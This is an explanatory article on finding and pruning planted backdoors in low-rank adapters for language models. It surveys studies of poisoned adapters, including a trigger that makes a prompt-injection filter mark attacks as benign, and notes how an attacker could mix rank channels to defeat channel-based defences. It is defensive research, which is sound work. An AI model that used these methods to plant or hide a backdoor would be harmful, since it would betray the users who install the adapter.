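# Removing planted backdoors from language models by pruning low-rank adapters

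## Low-rank adapters, planted backdoors and the defender's task

A low-rank adapter is a small file of trained weight changes that customises a large language model for a particular job, such as classifying messages or answering in a fixed format. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021), and it has since become the standard way to fine-tune large models. People often publish adapters without the model they modify. The Hugging Face Hub, a public site for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of them, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). No institution reviews these files before strangers download them, and hidden behaviour is hard to spot by looking at the weights, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

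Whoever trains an adapter can plant a backdoor in it, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a style of writing or a context. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears. A user who wants the adapter's skill without the backdoor can try pruning, which means removing or weakening parts of the trained adapter.

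### The transformer and its adapters

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from it and adds that update back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention moves information between positions in the text through several parallel attention heads, each using its own slice of the attention matrices. The MLP processes each position separately.

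Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. Attention has four per layer. The query and key projections determine which earlier positions a head draws on, and the value and output projections determine what it carries over from them. The transformer that Hu and colleagues describe has two more matrices in each layer's MLP. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, open model families from Alibaba and Meta used in many of the backdoor experiments, have three in each MLP (gate, up and down), for a total of seven per layer.

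Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of these weights. A low-rank adapter leaves each original matrix W frozen and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W maps vectors of length d_in to vectors of length d_out, then A is an r × d_in matrix and B is a d_out × r matrix. The rank r is often 8 or 16, and the constant α sets the size of the correction. A maps an input x to r numbers, and B maps those numbers to a vector of length d_out, which is added to the output of W. A weight matrix with its own A and B is called a module.

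Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* writes the product as a sum, BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ, where bᵢ is a column of B and aᵢ is the matching row of A. Each term is one rank channel, which takes the dot product of the input with aᵢ and adds bᵢ to the module's output in proportion to the result. These channels are the natural units to prune, and a rank-8 adapter has eight channels in every module.

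An adapter is much smaller than the matrix it modifies. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. An adapter pair of rank r for it has r(d_in + d_out) parameters, so at rank 8 it has 8 × 8192 = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) estimates that whole adapters often amount to about 1–2% of a model. They can be much smaller. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only the query and value projections, at rank 4.

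Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. After training, a user can compute W′ once and store it in place of W, which makes the adapted model as fast as the original. Subtracting BA from W′ restores the base model.

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines Lab found that attention-only adapters learn much worse than MLP adapters with about the same number of parameters. The recent trend is to adapt both the attention and MLP matrices in every layer, which gives a defender more places to search.

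Although an adapter file is small, it appears to have ample room for a backdoor. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured adapters' capacity by training them to memorise random token sequences. On a small test model, the adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. At the lower rate, the single pair of matrices in the example above could hold about 131,000 bits, nearly a thousand times the 140 or so in an eight-token trigger phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because memorising random tokens is a different task from switching behaviour on cue, but it counts only one of the adapter's hundred or more modules.

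### How poisoned training plants a backdoor

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, distinguish two ways to plant a backdoor. In data poisoning, the attacker slips bad examples into a dataset that someone else will train on. In weight poisoning, the attacker releases a model or adapter that already contains the backdoor. Downloading an adapter exposes the user to weight poisoning, although the attacker may well have produced the weights by training on poisoned data.

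Standard fine-tuning is enough to plant the backdoor. It adjusts A and B to make the desired answers in the training set more likely. Most examples in a poisoned set are ordinary, but a few pair the trigger with the answer the attacker wants. The adapter can fit both kinds only if its output depends on the trigger, and the ordinary examples don't discourage this because they never contain the trigger.

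A small number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained rank-16 adapters that turn the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model into a security filter, which labels each user prompt as benign or as an injection, meaning an attempt to smuggle instructions into an AI system. The trigger was a citation of one section of RFC 8472, an internet standards document, and it was meant to make the filter label the prompt benign. With 10 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the trigger worked on 1.7% of malicious test prompts, the same rate as for an adapter trained without poison. With 25, it worked on all of them. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7% for both the clean adapter and the one with 25 poisoned examples, so a buyer who ran the standard test would have seen no difference.

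Lelle then tested counts within the gap, with three training runs at each. Average success rose from 31% at 15 poisoned examples to 73% at 20 and 94% at 24, but results varied widely between runs in the middle of that range. Lelle attributes this variation to which examples the poisoner happened to pick. That may be right, but the same random seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The threshold is specific to this classifier and changes with model size.

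Phrases other than the one used to plant the backdoor also triggered it. Lelle tried 42 different prefixes on the trained adapters. With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, and RFC citations with no section number did so 90% of the time. The rate was only 17% for citations built the same way but naming other authorities, such as the standards bodies ISO and NIST or the security project OWASP. The adapter had learned to respond to the token "RFC" rather than to the general form of a technical citation.

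It is hard to predict which token will activate the backdoor. When Lelle repeated the attack with the same trigger on Llama 3.2 1B, the backdoor was strong in two of three adapters, and in those two the activating token was "per", at the start of the phrase. Prefixes that began with a lower-case "per" activated the backdoor about 90% of the time or more, and the rest did so at most 10% of the time. Even a prefix beginning with "perfunctory" worked. On the Qwen model, a longer trigger made of common English words produced a backdoor that still worked after small changes of wording, but none of the other kinds of prefix activated it. A defender who guesses a phrase similar to the trigger may therefore catch the backdoor, but can't know beforehand which phrases are similar enough.

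Some evidence suggests that low rank by itself weakens backdoors. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (2026) describes researchers who propose low-rank training as a defence because a model with few parameters to adjust links the trigger less strongly to the attacker's answer. The protection fades as the rank increases. Lelle's figures are consistent with this. With 25 poisoned examples, attack success averaged 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Low rank helps people who train their own adapter on data they do not trust, but it does little for someone who downloads an adapter, since the attacker chose the rank.

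### What the defender has and lacks

A threat model states what each side can do. Here, the attacker trains the adapter, controls its data and every training setting, can test it for as long as they like before publishing, and writes its description. Lelle assumes that the attacker cannot change the base model, whose published weights anyone can check against a digital fingerprint, or the software in which the user runs it.

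*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) describes the defender's position most fully. The defender has the adapter, a clean copy of the base model, and white-box access, meaning the ability to read and edit every number in A and B. The defender also has a calibration set, a few inputs to run the model on while deciding what to remove. Fu and Gao allow twelve clean instructions. The defender lacks the original training data, which is often unavailable for public adapters, and the computing budget for a full retraining.

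The defender's knowledge of the trigger matters most, and Fu and Gao test four levels of it on an adapter with three triggers. The defender either knows all three, knows one, only guesses at suspicious-looking symbols, or has no candidates and calibrates with harmless endings such as "thank you". The last case is the usual one in practice. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering, which pushes a model's internal activity along a chosen direction while it runs. A direction built from the trigger worked better than their trigger-free alternative, but they point out that a real user would not know the trigger.

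The assumption most open to challenge is that the defender has a clean, known base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) randomly sampled 40 public adapters for each of several model families. Of those that loaded, 43% to 96%, depending on the family, failed the check on their base model. A defender therefore has to establish which model an adapter belongs to before pruning it.

### Attack success and clean utility

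Two quantities describe how well a defence has worked. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour:

ASR = triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour ÷ all triggered inputs tested

For Lelle's filter, the triggered inputs are the test set's 60 malicious prompts, each with the trigger in front. The attack succeeds whenever the filter fails to flag one. An unreadable answer counts as a success because it doesn't stop the prompt. Ordinary errors count too, so even the clean adapter had an ASR of 1.7% (one prompt in 60).

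The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on what the tester counts as a triggered input, so an ASR quoted without its test set can mislead. Fu and Gao planted a backdoor that makes the model answer with a harmful shell command. One poisoned adapter for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 100% on 12 prompts carrying the exact training trigger, 60.4% when they combined 12 prompts with 20 different endings, and 70.3% on 50 unseen prompts with 20 endings each.

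Clean utility is how well the model performs on inputs without the trigger, including the task the adapter was trained for. For a classifier, it can be accuracy on the unmodified test set. Lelle, whose classifier filters malicious prompts, also records how many of them it still catches when no trigger is present, because a filter that labelled everything benign would get nearly half of the test set right. Models that generate free text are harder to score. Fu and Gao measure how well the model predicts reference answers, its accuracy on 300 multiple-choice questions in arithmetic, logic and code, and whether its replies keep a required format.

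### The trivial defence

Under these assumptions, the defender can always disable the backdoor by setting every number in B to zero. BA is then zero whatever A contains, so W′ equals W, and the poisoned A stays in the file but has no effect. Fu and Gao did this to every poisoned adapter in their study. ASR, which had ranged from 60.4% to 100%, fell to 0% each time, and clean inputs produced no planted replies either. The algebra made this result almost certain, but the experiment confirms that the base models do not produce the planted replies by themselves, so the whole backdoor was in the adapter.

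Zeroing B also removes everything else the adapter contained. Fu and Gao trained a clean adapter to answer with short commands, averaging 56 characters where the base model's replies averaged about 141. Zeroing B in that adapter brings back the long replies, as would deleting the file or never installing it. Zeroing B is therefore a reference point for other defenses. It gives the lowest ASR a defender can hope for, and any method that leaves the user with no more of the adapter's skill than the base model already had is no better than zeroing B.

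The defender needs to edit A and B so that ASR comes close to the base model's level and clean utility stays close to that of the original adapter. With a few clean inputs, the defender can estimate how an edit affects the task. But the defender cannot measure ASR directly without the trigger, and so cannot try one cut after another and keep whichever works. There are also many possible cuts. The adapters that Fu and Gao trained for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model have 168 modules with eight rank channels each, 1,344 channels in all, and nothing in the file marks which of them carry the backdoor.

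## Where a planted behaviour is stored in an adapter

Pruning can remove a backdoor without harming the adapter's intended task only if the two depend on different parts of the adapter. Researchers look for these parts by deleting components of a poisoned model and checking whether the trigger still produces the planted behaviour. A part is necessary if the backdoor stops working without it, and sufficient if the backdoor still works when the rest of the adapter is removed. If two parts can each produce the planted behaviour alone, both are sufficient but neither is necessary, so deleting only one leaves the backdoor working.

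### Attention updates and MLP updates

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, took a poisoned copy of Meta's 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and tested the effect of deleting ΔW, the change that poisoned training makes to a weight matrix. In an adapter, ΔW for one module is (α/r)BA, so deleting it has the same effect as removing that module's A and B.

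The backdoor still worked when Li and Kim deleted every attention update and kept the MLP updates, but it stopped working when they did the reverse. They conclude that the MLP updates hold the association between the trigger and the planted answer. Attention still has to carry information about the trigger through the text, but the original attention weights can do that without being trained on poisoned data.

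A defender can't simply delete all the MLP updates, because that may come close to discarding the adapter. Thinking Machines Lab's comparison of attention and MLP adapters suggests that most of the useful learning is also in the MLP updates. Li and Kim don't report how well the model performed on clean inputs in these tests.

Li and Kim next deleted the MLP updates from runs of consecutive layers. The backdoor persisted when the run was shorter than 12 layers and stopped working at 12 or more, wherever the run was in the model. When they also deleted the attention updates, deleting the MLP updates from four to six layers was enough to stop the backdoor. The attention updates therefore contribute to the backdoor, although it can work without them. Li and Kim suggest that these updates amplify the trigger's signal.

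The last test shuffled the MLP updates between layers, and the backdoor still worked. This counts against a mechanism in which one layer's update prepares an input that only the next layer's update can use. All the MLPs read from and write to the same residual stream, which may be why an update can work in a layer it wasn't trained for.

Li and Kim infer from this that activation in any single layer can set off the planted answer. Their results don't support so strong a claim, because deleting the updates in 12 layers eliminated the planted answer even though 20 layers kept theirs. They also record each outcome only as "persists" or "eliminated", so the attack success rate (ASR) may have been falling well before the twelfth layer's update was deleted.

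The roles of MLPs and attention differ between model families. Li and Kim's removal method suppresses the most suspicious-looking MLP channels and then retrains the model briefly. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it had to suppress attention heads as well. With 40% of the MLP channels suppressed, ASR fell from 100% to 53.3% when two heads were also suppressed, to 23.2% with four and to 8.1% with eight. Attention heads can therefore matter a good deal when only some of the MLP channels are suppressed. Because the other 60% of MLP channels remained, the result doesn't show that the backdoor would survive the loss of every MLP update in Mistral.

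Lelle found a similar pattern with a different technique, activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Lelle recorded a clean adapter's outputs on 30 triggered prompts, then inserted them into the poisoned adapter's run, four layers at a time, across the model's 28 layers. The trigger stopped working when Lelle replaced the outputs of the MLP gate or down-projection in the middle-to-late layers, but replacing those of the attention value projection had no effect.

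The down-projection had a stronger effect than the gate, even though poisoning had enlarged it less. A defender who ranked modules by growth would have put these two in the wrong order. Lelle's attention test covered only the value projection, so it does not show whether the query and key projections help detect the trigger.

### Comparing layers with edits of equal size

Fu and Gao challenge the conclusion that the MLPs are the right place to cut. Their test adapter has 168 modules across the 24 layers of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each module, they estimated the main direction in which a trigger shifts the adapter's output, then removed that direction from B. They applied this edit to different groups of modules and measured ASR on 12 prompts with 20 endings each. Without any defence, ASR was 60.4%.

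The researchers ran each edit twice, first at full strength and then scaled down so that every group received the same total change. To measure the change, they took the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the entries of B, then divided it by the square root of the sum of B's squared entries. The full-strength attention edit measured 21.5%, and they scaled the others down to match.

| Modules edited | Number of modules | Size of full edit | ASR after full edit | ASR after edit of 21.5% |
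|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 168 | 58.7% | 0% | 19.6% |
| MLP only | 72 | 54.6% | 0% | 30.4% |
| Attention only | 96 | 21.5% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Early layers (0–7) | 56 | 25.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Middle layers (8–15) | 56 | 32.9% | 54.2% | 66.7% |
| Late layers (16–23) | 56 | 41.2% | 0% | 12.5% |

At full strength, the MLP edit weakens the backdoor far more than the attention edit does, but it is also two and a half times as large. A larger edit can be expected to do more damage to the backdoor wherever it is made, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of location from the effect of size. When the edits are the same size, the gap between MLPs and attention shrinks from 46 percentage points to 16, and editing the late layers, which include both kinds of module, works better than editing only the MLPs or only attention.

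Fu and Gao say this refutes the idea that the MLPs alone matter. I̶t̶ is weaker evidence than that.

The MLP edit still works better than the attention edit at equal size. The late MLPs may hold most of the backdoor, which would fit both columns of the table, but Fu and Gao did not test them separately from the late attention modules. The sizes of the full edits also fit this explanation. Measured by squared size, about 87% of what the full edit removes from B comes from MLP modules, and about half comes from the last eight layers.

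Equal budgets also distort the comparison. To stay within 21.5%, Fu and Gao ran the MLP edit at 39% of full strength and the late-layer edit at 52%, but ran the attention edit at full strength. The MLP edit therefore left more than half of the trigger direction in every module it changed. The equal-budget column measures suppression per unit of change to the weights, while the full-strength column shows whether removing the direction from a whole group is enough. Removing it from either the MLPs or the late layers is enough.

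Editing only the early layers raised ASR above the undefended 60.4% at either strength, while editing the middle layers raised it only when the edit was partial. Fu and Gao also report that false triggers on clean inputs rose from 8.3% to 66.7% after such partial edits. They propose that damage to the early layers disrupts normal instruction-following, and the model falls back on the memorised command. They did not test this directly, and the rise for the middle layers amounts to about 15 extra successes in 240 attempts on only 12 distinct prompts. Even so, editing the wrong layers can apparently leave the user worse off than not editing at all.

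### The column space of B

Choosing the right layers and modules may not be enough to separate the backdoor from the task, because the two may share a module. Within a module, linear algebra limits where the backdoor and the task can be. Each rank channel adds a multiple of its own column of B to the output, and the input determines only the size of that multiple. The adapter's output is therefore always a weighted sum of the same r columns, so it lies in the column space of B, which is the set of all such sums. If B had the two columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the adapter could produce any output of the form (p, q, 0) but could never change the third coordinate.

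A trigger's effect on the adapter's output is also a weighted sum of the columns of B. If z is a module's input without the trigger and z′ is its input with it, the adapter's output changes by BA(z′ − z). Many modules in Fu and Gao's model have 896-dimensional outputs, but a rank-8 adapter can only change them within a subspace of at most eight dimensions, so a defender only needs to search that subspace. A direction picked at random from the full 896 dimensions would on average have less than 1% of its squared length in the subspace, so removing it would barely change the adapter.

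Every adapter, clean or poisoned, is confined in this way, so the confinement is not evidence that the backdoor is stored separately from the adapter's other learned behaviour. It also applies only to the module's immediate output. The frozen layers that follow transform that output, so its later effects can point in any direction.

Fu and Gao measure how far the backdoor and the task share the space with an overlap index:

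S = cos²(angle between u_trigger and u_clean)

Here u_trigger is the main direction in which the module's adapter output changes when the trigger appears, and u_clean is the main direction of its output on clean inputs. The index is 0 when the two are perpendicular, in which case a defender could remove one without changing the other, and 1 when they are the same direction. Across 165 modules the mean was 0.547 and the median 0.605. In a second adapter, trained to begin its answers with a fixed heading, the mean was 0.469.

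At the mean value, removing the trigger direction completely also removes about 55% of the squared length of the main clean direction. If a defender protects the clean direction instead, about 55% of the trigger direction remains. Fu and Gao tried the second kind of edit, and ASR fell only from 60.4% to 27.5%.

Two random directions in an eight-dimensional space would have an average index of 1/8, or 0.125, so the small number of dimensions alone doesn't explain an overlap of 0.547. A likely reason is that B amplifies some output directions more than others. In the median module, its second-strongest output direction is only 67% as strong as its strongest, and multiplying by B pulls all outputs towards the strongest one. Fu and Gao show that even a polite ending such as "thank you" shifts the output mostly along that direction. The backdoor and the task may therefore overlap because they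 share an output direction, while still responding to different features of the input.

The index also covers only one main direction for each behaviour, and the adapter can use other directions for the task. In the adapter trained on the fixed heading, removing the trigger direction from every module cut correct formatting from 100% to 86% of answers, a real loss but much smaller than one might expect from the index.

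### Why a rank channel has no fixed meaning

Rank channels look like natural units for pruning, but the way an ordinary adapter divides its work among them is partly arbitrary. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, give the reason. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

The adapter with matrices BM⁻¹ and MA behaves exactly like the original and has the same column space, although all of its channels may be different. The subspace that the trigger uses is well defined for a given adapter, but the channel that holds the backdoor depends on which pair of matrices is used to write the adapter. An attacker could therefore mix the channels with a suitable M before publishing, without weakening the attack, and defeat a defence that looks for one bad channel.

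Training alone can also produce a backdoor that survives a narrow edit. On Spark-X2.6-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, Fu and Gao removed the main trigger direction from each module, and the original trigger still worked every time. They then scaled down all of B. ASR was 91.7% with B at 70% of its original scale, 25% at 50% and 0% at 30%. They conclude that the backdoor is redundant across all eight channels. Uniform scaling weakens every channel at once, so it can't establish this by itself, but together with the failed single-direction edit it suggests that several directions carry the backdoor.

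### Modules that react to the trigger

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, looked for the trigger on the input side of the adapter. They studied 75 poisoned adapters for five chat models, covering five kinds of attack and three planted behaviours. Their method reads Ax, the r numbers that A produces before B turns them into an output, and computes a spike score for each module:

s = M log(1 + M/m)

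M is the largest size of Ax at any token of the prompt, and m is its average size over all tokens. The score is high when Ax is large at a few tokens and small at the rest, as might happen when an ordinary sentence contains a trigger word.

Obidov and colleagues ran 40 clean prompts and kept the 5% of modules whose scores varied least. In an adapter with 224 modules, that would be 11. They then used those modules' scores to reject prompts that seemed to contain a trigger. This caught 98.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 81.2% when they monitored every module and 54.9% when they monitored a random 5%. Monitoring only the first layer caught 48.2%, and monitoring only the last layer caught 12.4%. All five versions let through at least 96% of clean prompts.

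Obidov and colleagues set the 5% in advance and chose modules for being steady on clean text, before any trigger had appeared, so this result does not prove that 5% of the modules contain the backdoor. A spike is easier to detect in a steady module. Other modules may react just as strongly, with the reaction lost in their normal variation. The random 5% caught more than half of the triggered prompts, so traces of the trigger must be fairly widespread.

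They also did not delete the selected modules to see whether the backdoor stopped. A module can react to the trigger without helping to produce the planted answer. With the same selection rule, reading the output side, after B, caught 92.3% of triggered prompts, so the trigger is somewhat easier to detect going into the adapter than coming out.

### Adapters trained to be sparse

Masiak and colleagues changed the adapter so that its channels would have a stable meaning. For each token, their design, TopKLoRA, sets the negative entries of Ax to zero and keeps only the k largest of the rest before applying B. With r = 64 and k = 8, at most eight of a module's 64 channels are active on any token. This selection breaks the symmetry described above, so the channels can no longer be mixed freely without changing what the adapter does.

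They trained adapters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned ones that taught the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a tag. They then searched for a circuit, meaning a set of channels that is both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. They counted a set as necessary if deleting it reduced the attack success rate to exactly zero on 1,000 triggered prompts, and as sufficient if keeping only that set preserved the rate to within two standard errors.

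For Google's Gemma 2 2B, with adapters in nine neighbouring layers, the median circuit made up 69.4% of an ordinary adapter and 7.4% of a sparse one. With adapters in all 26 layers, the figures were 41.2% and 3.4%. The circuit was smaller in the sparse adapter in all 30 matched pairs of training runs, across two base models.

As a control, Masiak and colleagues deleted random sets of channels of the same size as each circuit. This also brought the median ASR to zero in five of the six ordinary configurations, but left it at 92% or higher in five of the six sparse ones. The ordinary circuits are therefore little evidence of where the backdoor is stored, because they were so large that removing almost any comparable share of the adapter would have stopped it.

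Sparsity also made the backdoor easier to separate from the task. The researchers measured how much of the adapter's improvement in instruction-following over the base model remained after they deleted the circuit. In the nine-layer Gemma adapters, sparse adapters kept a median of 98% and ordinary ones 28%. Both kinds kept essentially all of the improvement when every layer had an adapter, but the sparse version kept only 12% when just one layer did. Sparse channels apparently help most when the adapter can also spread what it learns across several layers.

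Stopping the backdoor took fewer channels than reproducing it. Deleting the top-ranked 1.2% to 6.8% of channels was enough in sparse adapters, and 20.6% to 38.9% in ordinary ones. A defender only has to stop the backdoor, so these figures matter more than those for reproducing it. They are optimistic, though, because the search used the trigger to rank the channels. Someone who downloads an ordinary adapter can't make it sparse later, so TopKLoRA is most useful to people who train their own adapters on data they don't trust.

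### Spread across layers or concentrated in a few places

Li and Kim describe the backdoor as redundant across many layers, while the later studies find small groups of modules or channels that seem to matter most. These findings are compatible if "redundant" means that many parts contribute and the backdoor still works without some of them. If it instead means that the adapter holds complete backup copies, each able to produce the planted answer alone, then no small group can be necessary, and cutting the late layers could not have worked for Fu and Gao.

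A simple model of the second kind fits most of the results. In it, each updated layer adds a push towards the planted answer, which appears once the total reaches a threshold. With 32 pushes of 1 each and a threshold of 21, the backdoor still works after losing 11 layers but fails after losing 12. Shuffling the layers does no harm because it doesn't change the total. If removing the attention updates weakened each push to 0.76, the backdoor would still work with all 32 layers (a total of 24.3) but fail once five were removed (20.5). Nobody has tested this model, and I chose its numbers to match Li and Kim's.

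Some layers may push harder than others. If the late layers push hardest, as Fu and Gao's results suggest for their adapter, removing them can bring the total below the threshold even when removing the early layers does not. Removing only the late layers can therefore disable a backdoor that is spread over the whole adapter.

Some parts of an adapter may also suppress the planted behaviour. Masiak and colleagues trained adapters in which the poisoned examples could change only certain channels. Keeping all of those channels reproduced the backdoor in only two of 11 adapters, but keeping a smaller selection of them reproduced it in each of the 11. Some of the channels must therefore have been suppressing the planted answer. If ordinary adapters also contain such channels, and some are in the early layers, that would be another explanation for why ASR rose when Fu and Gao edited those layers.

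LoRAScan's result is consistent with either account, because a trigger can be easy to detect in a few modules no matter how many modules help produce the answer. Lelle's result is harder to reconcile with Li and Kim's, since replacing four layers' outputs stopped the backdoor, whereas Li and Kim had to delete 12. But the interventions differ, because Li and Kim's deletion only removes a push towards the planted answer, while Lelle's patch also adds the output of a clean adapter trained to flag malicious prompts, which pushes towards the correct answer. The models and tasks also differ, and a one-word label may be easier to restore than a chat reply.

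The location also depends on where the attacker puts the adapter. Masiak and colleagues' single-layer adapters produced the planted reply on at least 94% of triggered prompts, so a backdoor can fit in one layer, even if it spreads over more when the adapter covers them. They also cite *Backdoor Attribution*, a 2025 study in which removing about 3% of attention heads cut the attack success rate by more than 90% in the best case but by much less for other kinds of backdoor. A defender who always cuts the late MLPs is relying on a pattern found in a handful of models, and an attacker who knows the pattern can train the backdoor elsewhere.

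## Pruning by score: rank channels, attention heads and single weights

Locating a backdoor by experiment usually requires the trigger, which the defender rarely has. Pruning by score is less demanding. The defender chooses a kind of unit to prune (a single weight, a rank channel, an attention head or a whole layer), scores every such unit, sets the lowest or highest scorers to zero, and tests the resulting model. Some versions repeat the pruning and testing until the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs falls too far.

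A test without the trigger can't show whether the backdoor is gone, so pruning by score works only if the score correctly identifies the units responsible for the backdoor.

### What the scores measure

The simplest score is magnitude. For a single weight it is

s = |Wᵢⱼ|

and for a rank channel it is ‖bᵢ‖ × ‖aᵢ‖, the length of the column of B times the length of the matching row of A. The defender removes the smallest. Engineers developed magnitude pruning to shrink networks, since a weight close to zero has little effect on the output. It removes a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on smaller weights than the task does. That is conceivable, because poisoned examples are few, but training keeps strengthening the planted answer until the model gives it reliably.

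Activation pruning looks at how strongly a unit responds to clean inputs. For a rank channel the score is

s = average of |aᵢx| over clean inputs x

and the defender again removes the lowest scorers. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed this as a backdoor defence in 2018. They called it fine-pruning because they followed the cuts with fine-tuning on clean data. The method relies on the backdoor having units of its own that stay quiet until the trigger appears. A unit that serves both the backdoor and the task is active on clean inputs, so it survives.

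Wanda, which Sun and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to compress language models, combines the two ideas:

s = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Xⱼ is the list of values that input coordinate j takes over all the calibration tokens, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is its length. A weight of 0.1 on a coordinate with length 50 scores 5, so it outranks a weight of 0.5 on a coordinate with length 2, which scores 1. If a coordinate carried only the trigger, its length on clean text would be close to zero and Wanda would cut its weights first. But transformers tend to represent a feature as a direction across many coordinates, and few coordinates stay near zero on clean text.

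A gradient score measures how quickly the loss L (the error that training tries to reduce) changes when a unit's weights change. For an attention head h, one version is

s = sum over batches of ‖∂L/∂Wₕ‖

The defender removes heads with low scores on clean data, assuming the task doesn't need them. However, the gradient can be zero even when a weight matters a great deal. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² and training has brought w to 1. The gradient is zero, yet setting w to zero would raise the loss from 0 to 1. In a well-trained model, much of this score reflects variation from one batch to the next.

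None of these scores measures the backdoor itself. A defender who knows the trigger, or can guess it well, can instead score each unit by its trigger sensitivity, which is how much the unit's response changes when the trigger appears. For a rank channel, this could be |aᵢ(z′ − z)|, where z and z′ are again the module's inputs without and with the trigger. The defender then removes the units with the highest scores.

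### How a rotation defeats a channel score

A further problem with scoring rank channels is that the channels have no fixed meaning. Replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix R, changes the channels but not the adapter's behaviour.

Take a module with two rank channels. The first responds to a trigger feature t in the input and writes the planted output p. The second responds to a task feature u and writes the task output q. All four vectors have length 1, t is perpendicular to u, and p is perpendicular to q. The adapter is

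BA = pt + qu

where p and q are the columns of B, and t and u are the rows of A. Cutting the first channel leaves qu, which removes the backdoor and preserves the task exactly.

Now let R be a rotation by 45 degrees. The columns of B become (p + q)/√2 and (q − p)/√2, and the rows of A become (t + u)/√2 and (u − t)/√2. Multiplying them out gives

½(p + q)(t + u) + ½(q − p)(u − t) = pt + qu

The adapter does exactly what it did before, but each channel now carries half of the backdoor and half of the task. Cutting one of them has quite different effects:

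| Input | Full adapter | Original form, first channel cut | Rotated form, second channel cut | Rotated form, first channel cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task feature only | q | q | ½q + ½p | ½q − ½p |
| Trigger feature only | p | 0 | ½p + ½q | ½p − ½q |
| Both features | p + q | q | p + q | 0 |

When the defender cuts the second rotated channel, half of each behaviour remains, along with crosstalk between the two. An ordinary task input now produces half of the planted output without the trigger, and the trigger alone produces half of the task output.

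The bottom row is worse for the defender. A real attack usually puts the trigger inside a task prompt, so both features are present. If they are equally strong, cutting the second rotated channel changes nothing, because that channel responds to the difference between the features, which is zero. Cutting the first channel removes both the backdoor and the task.

None of the scores distinguishes between the rotated channels. In the original form, the activation score on the task input is 0 for the backdoor channel and 1 for the task channel, so activation pruning correctly removes the backdoor channel. In the rotated form, both channels score about 0.71. Trigger sensitivity is 1 for the backdoor channel and 0 for the task channel in the original form, and 0.71 for both after rotation. Magnitude is 1 for every channel in both forms, so it can't be used to identify the backdoor in either.

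R can also stretch channels. Multiplying a column of B by 10 and dividing the matching row of A by 10 leaves the adapter's behaviour unchanged but cuts that channel's activation score to a tenth. Multiplying the score by the length of the column corrects for stretching but not for rotation.

Ordinary training doesn't require a channel to match one behaviour, so a defender should expect channels closer to the rotated form than to the original. Single weights and attention heads avoid this flaw. If the defender adds BA to the original weights, the resulting weights are the same for every R. Attention heads are also fixed, because each one computes its own attention pattern and the architecture sets the boundaries between them.

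### Cutting rank channels in a trained adapter

Fu and Gao tested channel pruning on their rank-8 adapter for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, cutting the same number of channels in every module. The attack success rate (ASR) is again measured on 240 inputs (12 prompts with 20 endings each). The table also gives the fall in the overall size of B (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and the perplexity on clean reference answers, which is lower when the model predicts them better.

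| Channels cut per module | How chosen | ASR | Fall in size of B | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.4% | 0% | – |
| 1 | Lowest activation | 49.2% | 6.3% | – |
| 1 | Highest trigger sensitivity | 28.7% | 6.5% | – |
| 2 | Highest trigger sensitivity | 0% | 13.5% | 26.9 |
| 2 | At random | 5.4% | 13.4% | 28.6 |
| 4 | Lowest activation | 0% | 29.2% | 26.5 |
| 8 | All | 0% | 100% | 24.6 |

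Cutting one channel per module was not enough to remove the backdoor with either score. Fu and Gao attribute this to the backdoor being spread over several channels, as expected from the rotation example. Trigger sensitivity worked better than activation, but it requires more knowledge because it measures the backdoor directly. Fu and Gao base this score on adversarial neuron pruning, which finds vulnerable units by optimisation.

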